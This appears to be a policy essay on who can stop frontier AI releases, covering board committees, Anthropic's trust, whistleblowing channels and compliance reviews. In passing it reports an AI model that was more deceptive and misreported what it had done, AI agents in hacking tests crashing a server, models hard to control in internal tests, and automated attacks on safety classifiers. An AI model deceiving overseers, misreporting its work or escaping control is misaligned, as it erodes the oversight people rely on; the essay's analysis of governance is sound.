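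The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A team that knows the committee will ask for a missing test has a reason to run it beforehand, and the public would never hear about the delay.

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than delaying it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell people what it had or had not done, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to journalists, but it is unclear whether the committee asked for it. If management decided alone, the cancellation suggests that the executives were cautious but is little evidence about the board.

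The committee's part in the Hugging Face affair is just as unclear. On June 27, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures. After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

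### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT's greatest power is that it elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain from a profitable but dangerous release. In Anthropic's original 2023 description of the trust, the trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors, so the chief executive did not choose them.

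The trustees could get a chief executive dismissed through the board, but this is a slow way to stop a model. They would first have to elect directors who shared their concerns. Those directors would then have to act, and the model might already be on sale by that time.

The LTBT's powers over particular risk assessments are newer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trustees. The company has promised to carry out any review the LTBT requests, in public or in private. Without the LTBT's power to approve reviewers, managers worried about criticism might choose somebody friendly.

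Under Anthropic's current policy, the LTBT can also decide by itself that the public version of a Risk Report omits important information. If the report covers "highly capable" models, such omissions require Anthropic to commission an external review. However, the review is compulsory only if the company has also concluded that a model can automate AI research to a specified degree, and the policy doesn't give the trustees a separate say in that decision.

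None of these rights is a general veto. A Risk Report needs approval from the LTBT and the board only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concede that a model is risky but argue that its medical benefits justify releasing it, whatever competitors do. That argument doesn't rely on marginal risk, so the report would not need approval. The trustees could demand an external review, but Anthropic could release the model during the 30 days the reviewers have to comment.

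The company's board can also change the policy without the LTBT's approval, as long as it consults the LTBT first. It could therefore remove the trustees' rights over Risk Reports against their wishes, although directors who did so would risk losing their seats. There appears to be no public record of the LTBT or Anthropic's board delaying a release. They may have done so privately, or the executives may have been careful enough that neither body needed to.

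### What Anthropic's shareholders can do

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the proposed dual-class share structure, which Fortune described that month, the LTBT would keep its right to elect most of the board. On almost everything else, a single special share would carry 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders would hold that share through a company of their own, so they could outvote all other shareholders combined.

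Outside shareholders would get a financial stake they could sell, but almost no control. This has a safety advantage, because investors angry about a delayed model could not vote out the people who delayed it. But they would be equally powerless if the founders became reckless. Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the seven founders, so this part of the structure mostly protects management from outsiders.

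The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the special vote. Their control would then depend much less on how much of the company they own. That control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

The LTBT's power has no end date, but it can be amended. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule is still in force and the special share counts towards the supermajority, weakening the LTBT would require both the founders and a good number of outside investors. That would be a real protection, but it depends on the rule's exact terms.

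### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about who could stop a release at the other large American developers. Their voting structures suggest the board is not the strongest check. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair and controls a majority of the votes, so directors who overruled him could soon lose their seats. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes. They could probably overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but they have no published duty to do so on safety grounds. SpaceX, which Musk runs and has long controlled, acquired xAI in 2026.

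All three companies may have internal committees that regularly delay models. They have not published anything comparable to the written powers of OpenAI's committee or the LTBT. (The Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026, also deals with board committees.)

### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new releases. Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, with users in India without the board's approval, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey drawn from her book *The Optimist*.

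According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which the subject had not come up. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that only one had been approved.

The test itself probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit about what appears to be the same release. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she thought the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her point is a good one, because a company that skips an approval when the model is fairly harmless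 gives its staff a reason to treat the approval as optional.

The directors could have demanded an explanation, disciplined the executives or insisted that Microsoft stop the test, but only once they knew about it, and they learned of it by luck. There is no public sign that anyone was penalized, but the incident seems to have made the directors less willing to trust what Altman told them.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

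On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and removed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members (Toner, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) supported the removal. The nonprofit board had the legal authority to do this without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

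The directors had been worried for some time. Sutskever testified that he had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Altman recalled telling the directors that this was "a terrible way to execute" such a decision (Lopatto, 2026). They replied that it was too late to stop it.

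Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after the board fired him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed the employees' letter. Many employees had money at stake too, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while Adam D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor joined as chair.

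The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

The case comes close to showing that a board cannot dismiss a popular chief executive without a good public explanation, but I do not think it shows that a board can never overrule one. The directors gave staff almost no evidence for their accusation, and their decision threatened the jobs and savings of nearly everyone at the company. A three-week delay to a model threatens far less, so a board could probably impose one without a revolt. Still, a director thinking of defying Altman today knows that three of the four people who did so in 2023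 had left the board within days.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised that over four years it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The team does not appear to have received the promised computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it, and that the team never got close to 20%. He cited about six people familiar with the team's work. They were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with the company. But Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter.

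Part of the problem was that the promise was hard to measure. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023, the team might have been entitled to 20 units in each of the four years, or to 20 in total, which is only 5 a year. OpenAI also did not say how much the team should have by the end of the first year. Executives could turn down each request and still say that the rest would come later.

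Executives controlled the computing power, and OpenAI's public promise didn't make any board member responsible for checking that the team received its share. The team initially had a representative on the board, Sutskever, but he lost his seat after the attempt to remove Altman. By the time the board created the Safety and Security Committee, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that other teams now do some of its research, which is better than abandoning the work but isn't what OpenAI promised.

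### Should executives have the last word?

There is a reasonable case for leaving these decisions to executives. They can act within hours, while a committee of part-time directors may need days to meet and read the evidence. They also work with the models and with the people who test them. When one person decides, it is clear who is to blame. A board that second-guessed every release might also make executives less careful, since they could count on the board to catch their mistakes.

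The need for speed is a strong reason to let executives stop something without waiting for a quorum, such as an AI agent that is attacking another company. It is a much weaker reason to let them release a model alone, because a release can usually wait a week, though there are exceptions, such as an update that fixes a dangerous flaw. A company could let any senior safety executive pause a model immediately and still require the committee's consent before it goes on sale. OpenAI's committee may already work roughly like this, since Kolter spoke of a "final review", but the company has not published the procedure.

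The argument from expertise depends on who the directors are. Kolter and Christiano know the field well, and a few staff of their own would let them check management's evidence. Responsibility could also stay clear if the chief executive answered for proposing a release and the committee for allowing it.

A more sceptical reply is that directors should not decide either. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI for withholding the model but thinks it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to make such decisions. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the cancellation, and competitors that are behind have an even stronger incentive to take risks. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. A committee that must ignore shareholders' interests answers part of this objection, but it cannot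 stop a rival from releasing a similar model the following week.

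## Can employees report a breach safely?

OpenAI's directors learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India because an employee happened to mention it. Employees see things that no published document shows, such as a skipped test, an awkward result cut from a draft, or a safeguard turned off to meet a deadline. Their reports make a breach much harder to hide. But the person who reports a breach takes nearly all the risk. They could lose their job and valuable shares, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

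### Anthropic's procedure

In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of the RSP. Anthropic was the second large AI developer to publish a reporting policy, after OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies. The policy covers only breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other violations of the law or its own rules under unpublished policies.

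Since February 2026, an Anthropic engineer who suspects that a team skipped a required test has been able to start by asking informally whether this would be a violation. Anthropic described the change in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The informal step helps because the RSP leaves much to interpretation, and many people would hesitate to formally accuse a colleague of something that may turn out to be allowed.

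If the engineer goes ahead, they choose a recipient, who need not be the RSO, and can give their name or use an anonymous line that relies on NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Anthropic must then investigate promptly and correct any breach it confirms. If the breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, without waiting for the usual quarterly update. It may also tell the public, though it has not promised to. (Anonymity helps less than it seems to in a small team. If only four people knew about the skipped test, the RSO could probably guess who complained.)

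The route for complaints about the RSO has improved. Under the December 2025 version, they went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with Jared Kaplan, then the RSO, and is the chief executive's sister. At least one recipient must now be a board member, but Anthropic makes no similar promise for complaints about the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. It also gave none for deadlines or a right to appeal, so an engineer who heard nothing for two months would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken its promise to be prompt.

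### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) covers concerns ranging from fraud to unsafe models. Staff can report to their manager, the compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line", among other channels. The next steps depend on whether the report is about misconduct or is an "AI Safety Concern".

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks that whoever handles it has no conflict of interest. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether somebody broke a law or a policy. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may contact them again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

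When an employee raises a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can conclude that this happened, or pass the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not "a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it.

The lighter process suits many safety concerns because they are disagreements about a judgement, which an investigator can't settle by reading emails. But OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern and treats *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who reports a skipped test would therefore seem to get a formal investigation only if the team skipped it on purpose, and it might take an investigation to establish that.

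The policy is still much better than its three-page predecessor from 2024. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. AIWI found no appeals process, no direct route to the board's committee and no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI may have these in practice, but employees can't rely on them when deciding whether to speak up.

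### Agreements not to criticise the company

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake.

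After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take back vested shares, dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns. In July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* described a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI published its reporting policy that October. It had opened the Integrity Line in April, before the dispute became public, so press coverage seems to have done more than the company's own channels to change the agreements.

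OpenAI now says it has non-disparagement agreements only in specific cases where both sides promise not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit what people say in public. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause exists.

Meta has enforced one of these agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed it when she left and later published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute was not about an AI safety framework, but an AI researcher at Meta who had signed a similar clause would have good reason to take it seriously.

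### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

Three of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index gave new answers to its whistleblowing questions. Google DeepMind, which has not published its policy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied that nothing had changed since the previous year. The other four, including xAI, did not complete the survey.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
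|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the policy? | Yes | Yes, for breaches of the RSP; a broader policy is internal | No, only a summary |
| Does it protect former employees? | Did not select this option | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover misleading outsiders about AI? | Did not select this option | Yes | Yes |
| Do any agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks? | Yes, but they limit only public disclosure | No | No answer shown |

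All three said that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers without management's approval. Meta added that it is developing a channel that would send reports of safety framework breaches to its chief AI officer, among others.

The companies filled in the survey themselves, and one of OpenAI's answers is hard to reconcile with its written policy. OpenAI said that it broadly protects staff who take serious concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentions only government agencies. Its policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and the policy's European appendix warns that the law may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances.

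### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework may also break the law. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has done this can report it to the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

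The law gives narrower protection to someone who reports a danger when no law has been broken. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents qualify, and it is unclear whether that includes, for example, a security engineer. The danger must also be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Contractors generally have no protection for either kind of report, although AI companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models. San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of the bill covered contractors.

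Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and report to the board every quarter. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company that LawAI could identify from public information as meeting both conditions.

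The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is a negligible amount for a company of that size. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

European Union law protects more kinds of people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it applies to breaches of EU law, so it may not protect someone who reports that a company broke a voluntary promise.

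The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Existing federal law can disadvantage people who try to resolve a problem internally. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law that protects people who report violations to the SEC, does not protect those who complain only to their employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would cover contractors and protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody had broken a law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US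 Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress.

### Taking concerns to the press

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the news site Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

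OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

The article is good evidence that some people at both companies are seriously worried, but weak evidence of how many. "Many employees" could mean 30 people or 1,000, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. The concerns are mostly about whether the models are safe, not whether anyone broke a safety framework, so a channel built to find rule-breaking may do little for employees who raise them. SB 53 does not clearly protect employees who talk to a reporter instead, because it lists only public authorities and certain people inside the company as recipients of reports.

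An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and publicly criticised the industry. Fortune (2026) quoted his claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, many of the worried employees can already speak to executives directly, and a better hotline would not change much.

### How often do employees use these channels?

None of the nine companies in the index regularly publishes how many reports it receives, how many it confirms or how many people complain of retaliation. Anthropic informally shared some information about how its reporting system is used during a review with METR, and has promised to monitor the system. Large companies can evidently publish whistleblowing statistics, since Siemens and Microsoft (which the index does not cover) do so every year.

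A few alleged cases of retaliation are public, and all are hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

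In October three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In a case like this, both accounts could be true, because an employee who copies documents to prove a breach may give the company a genuine reason to dismiss them.

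AIWI points out that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who first reported internally, but 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had done the same. People whose employers treated them well after an internal report also had less reason to contact the SEC, so the figures don't show how often internal reporting leads to retaliation.

Even an exact count of reports would not show how many breaches occurred. If a company received two reports in a year, there may have been only two breaches, or there may have been 20, most of which went unreported. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' reporting policies, though it is a campaign group with a stake in that conclusion. Staff may also fix small breaches in an ordinary chat channel, where nobody would count them.

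A few more numbers would make the count easier to interpret. If nearly all reports are anonymous, staff probably don't trust the company to protect them. An anonymous survey could ask whether people would feel safe reporting a breach, and whether they had seen one and kept quiet. Companies subject to SB 53's reporting duties must already update their boards on these reports every quarter, so publishing the totals would take very little extra work.

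## What do annual compliance reviews check, and what have they found?

In a compliance review, the company or an outsider looks for breaches on a schedule, so it can find ones that nobody noticed or was willing to report to a hotline. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise regular reviews, but the only detailed public list of a company's own shortfalls appears to be the one Anthropic published in October 2024.

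### Compliance, adequacy and risk

Suppose a company's policy requires it to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. A reviewer could ask three questions about that policy:

1. Did the company follow it? The reviewer would look for the test records and check the dates.
2. Is it adequate? The reviewer would ask whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.
3. Did it reduce risk? The reviewer would look for a safeguard that the company added, or a release that it delayed, because of the policy.

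A company can pass a compliance review by running easy tests on time, even if those tests would miss a dangerous model, and can fail one by finishing excellent tests a week late. Compliance is the easiest of the three to check, because the reviewer can compare the company's records with its written policy. The policy's effect on risk is the hardest, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

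| Review | Compliance | Adequacy of the policy | Effect on risk | How often | Promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal review | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | "Regularly" | No |
| Anthropic's third-party review | Yes, for the main procedures | No | No | About once a year | No |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Partly; they cover departures from described safeguards | No | They assess the level of risk, not the policy's effect on it | Every three to six months | Yes, with redactions |
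| OpenAI's legal and compliance reviews | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Ongoing | No |
| OpenAI's Framework Assessment | Yes, for the EU code | Yes | No | At least every 12 months | No, only material changes to the framework |

Anthropic says its third-party review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the RSO approved a Risk Report, but would not judge whether they should have. Because the task is narrow, two competent reviewers would probably reach the same answer, and they would not need to be experts on biological weapons. But a procedural reviewer can check only that Anthropic made a case for going ahead. Anthropic's policy now rests largely on that case, and thezvi objects that "They decide what is a good argument."

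OpenAI's Framework Assessment covers its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal duties. The legal department decides which factors to consider, such as new laws, more capable models and incidents elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the framework, but only "for the EU Code of Practice", and it makes no matching promise for California. In practice, fixing a broken test for Europe would usually fix it for California too, since the company sells much the same models in both places.

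A drawback of giving this job to lawyers is that they may want to protect the company, which gives them a reason to keep the list of breaches short or confidential. Breaking a published framework can be illegal under California's SB 53, so a candid list could become evidence against the company. The Preparedness Framework, which governs OpenAI's release decisions, has its own yearly review, but that review checks whether the framework is still sufficient, not whether staff followed it.

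Other developers have promised less. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework assigns the company's AGI Safety Council to review periodically how the company carries the framework out, but sets no interval. Microsoft's 2025 framework provides for a discussion every six months of how to improve the framework, which concerns whether it is adequate rather than whether Microsoft has followed it. Meta does not appear to have promised a regular compliance review. SB 53 now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate.

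### Anthropic's 2024 self-review

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its RSP in October 2024, it checked how well it had followed the old one. It reported four shortfalls, all in its tests for dangerous capabilities, and judged that each posed minimal risk.

Anthropic's old policy called for new tests every three months, and the company finished the latest round three days late. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The new policy clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months.

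Anthropic's old policy specified placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could work on its own. The company used different tasks without revising the policy, although on one reading it should have done so. It thought the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer had to name its tests in advance, but had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. Testers could then drop a poor test quickly, though a later reviewer would have less to check their conduct against.

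**Missing elicitation techniques.** Some tests left out basic methods, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, one attempt will probably make it look incapable, but the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

An attacker can try ten times, so the second figure is often more relevant. Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It responded by starting to track such gaps systematically.

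**An unproven safety buffer.** Anthropic was supposed to design its tests so that a model that passed would still need six times as much effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) to reach the danger point. It also had to test again after every fourfold increase, so the next test would come before the danger point, with a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. In one domain, Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the buffer. It concluded that nobody could yet predict with confidence how far a model was from danger, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for informal estimates.

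Three of the four remedies therefore changed the policy, and only one, tracking elicitation gaps, changed what staff did. Some of these policy changes were sensible, because a rule that nobody knows how to follow gives little protection. But a company that responds to most breaches by relaxing the rule will look more compliant the next year even if its models are no safer.

The self-review is valuable evidence because it disclosed a three-day delay that no outsider would have noticed, and a company that only wanted to look good could have left that out. But Anthropic did not explain who carried out the review, how many decisions it covered, or whether it included security, contracts and reports to the board. The lack of findings in those areas could mean that everything was in order or that nobody checked.

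### Was six months a reasonable remedy?

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. A less flattering interpretation is that the company missed a deadline by about 3% and responded by doubling the time allowed, even though a two-week grace period would have solved the lateness.

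Which reading is right depends on how much better the slower tests were. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability at a random moment between tests. If the tests always detect it, the ability goes unnoticed for an average of 1.5 months when tests are three months apart, and three months when they are six months apart. But rushed tests may miss it. If each three-month test has only a 50% chance of detecting the ability, the average delay rises to 4.5 months. Six-month tests with a 90% chance would have an average delay of about 3.7 months, so Anthropic's change would make people safer. If the three-month tests have a 70% chance, their average delay is about 2.8 months, and the change would make people less safe.

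Anthropic does not appear to have published detection rates for either schedule, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers. The interval mattered mostly for improvements made after a model's main training, because a fourfold increase in effective compute still triggered new tests. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which now requires a Risk Report at least every six months.

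### Later findings

Anthropic does not appear to have published another list like the one from 2024. Since October of that year, it has promised a third-party compliance review about once a year, so roughly two should have taken place by now, but no report from one appears to be public. This isn't a breach, because Anthropic promised only to commission the reviews, and it may have received them privately. But outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews took place. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the reviewer's name, the date and the number of findings.

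OpenAI's first Framework Assessments are also hard to find. The company counts the 12 months from when the California law and the EU code took effect. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so the first California assessment is due by the start of 2027. European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, which would put the first European assessment in August 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published the European assessment and had not promised to, though European regulators may know more than the public.

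Anthropic disclosed the most serious lapse to emerge since 2024 in a risk assessment, its August *Risk Report* (2026). Its bioweapon classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for help with biological weapons, had been off for some of its contractors' work. The gap lasted 11 months and covered 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The number does not show that anyone sought help with a weapon, and contractors are easier to identify than the general public, so the actual danger may have been small.

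Anthropic also downgraded one of its February verdicts. When it wrote its first Risk Report that month, it had evidently not accounted for the missing filters. A compliance review that compared the list of safeguards with the systems actually running might have caught the problem earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a mistake that made its previous report look worse.

### How Anthropic grades its own goals

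Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety improvements with target dates. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly. It keeps a dated log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) and preserves the original wording and deadlines in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Goal | First target date | Anthropic's account of the result |
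|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Complete by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Complete on March 29 |
| Analyse an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Complete as of July 8 |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to a particular model | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
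| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done; retired on October 19 |
| Outperform outside testers at defeating safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Complete on October 6, 2026 |

The grade for the last goal is the most convincing because Anthropic had set a test in advance that it could have failed, although it also ran the test itself. It had said in February that its internal methods must find more substantial weaknesses than its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to get around its safeguards. It then compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months.

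The grade for the secure research environment is more generous; a stricter grader might have called the goal partly achieved. Anthropic delayed this work by four and a half months to concentrate on improving security across the company. It eventually built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but put little effort into the physical security measures that the project was supposed to include.

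The hardest goal to grade concerns the Constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should behave. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. The lack of new findings could mean that the data was clean or that the check was weak. Planting known conflicts in the sample would help distinguish the two. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment "not as extensively as we had intended", and retired the goal 18 days after its target date.

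These grades measure progress on goals the company chose, so a good score is not evidence that the company followed its policy. The archive is still unusually useful because readers can see when a deadline moved and judge the explanation.

### What a useful review would produce

A useful compliance review starts with a reviewer who did not make the decisions. At Anthropic that should rule out the RSO, who approves releases and interprets the policy. For outside reviews of Risk Reports, Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and the LTBT must approve them. It has not promised either protection for the yearly compliance review. (Whether an internal audit department could do the job is a separate question.)

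The August 2026 Risk Report includes Claude's review of one of the report's risk assessments. An AI reviewer could read every record instead of a few, at low cost. But this assessment covered whether Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company, and a model that did so would be a poor judge of the assessment.

The reviewer also needs to choose which decisions to examine. Suppose a company made 40 decisions under its policy in a year and broke a rule in four of them. A reviewer who picks ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one breach, and picking 20 raises that to about 95%. If management picks the sample, the chance could be close to zero.

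Each finding should have an owner and a deadline, and someone should later check the fix. For the missing elicitation techniques, the company might require, from the next round of tests onward, at least ten attempts at each suitable task. It might also make one team leader responsible and have the reviewer check the results. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was now tracking such gaps, but it gave no deadline for closing them.

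METR may come closest to having the access a reviewer needs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. That work concerns the risks from Anthropic's models. If METR also checked a sample of decisions against the policy, the public would learn something about compliance.

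### Is once a year often enough?

A yearly review can come very late for a company that releases a model every three months. If staff skip a required test in January and the reviewer arrives in December, the company may have released three more models after making the same mistake. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters lasted 11 months, so a similar gap could open just after one yearly review and close before the next.

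The rules also change during the year. Six versions of Anthropic's policy were in force at some point in 2026, and a reviewer has to judge each decision by the version that applied when it was made. Good records make this manageable, but by December people will remember poorly why they did something in February.

Yearly reviews still suit questions that are easier to judge over a longer period, such as whether the board received its quarterly updates, whether the safety teams had enough staff, and whether last year's fixes lasted. Anthropic's experience with three-month testing also suggests that frequent checking can take time away from more useful work.

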